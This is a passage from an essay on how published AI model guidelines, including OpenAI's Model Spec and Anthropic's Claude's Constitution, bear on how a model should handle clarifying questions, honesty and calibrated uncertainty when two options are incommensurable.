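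The Spec also has models ask for clarification. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) had them ask when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals. A model that asks a clarifying question assumes that the user already has an answer. The deciders could answer every question about their goals and still not have ranked P and Q, so a model would also have to tell them that their goals don't settle the choice.

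Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, asks Claude to respect "the user's right to reach their own conclusions". One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person could. But Anthropic also considers "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" dishonest when they are given to avoid controversy. An AI that called every awkward question unsettled would break this rule. If it instead reported that P and Q are incommensurable, and gave the range of weights behind that judgement, it would be making a definite claim that others could dispute.

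In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart quotes Anthropic's general advice on ethics, to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", and wishes it were firmer. A model would follow this advice badly if it gave P and Q each a 50% chance of being better, because that leaves no probability for the view that neither is better and they aren't tied.

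Both documents describe what the companies want, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* web page warns that Claude may not always behave as intended.
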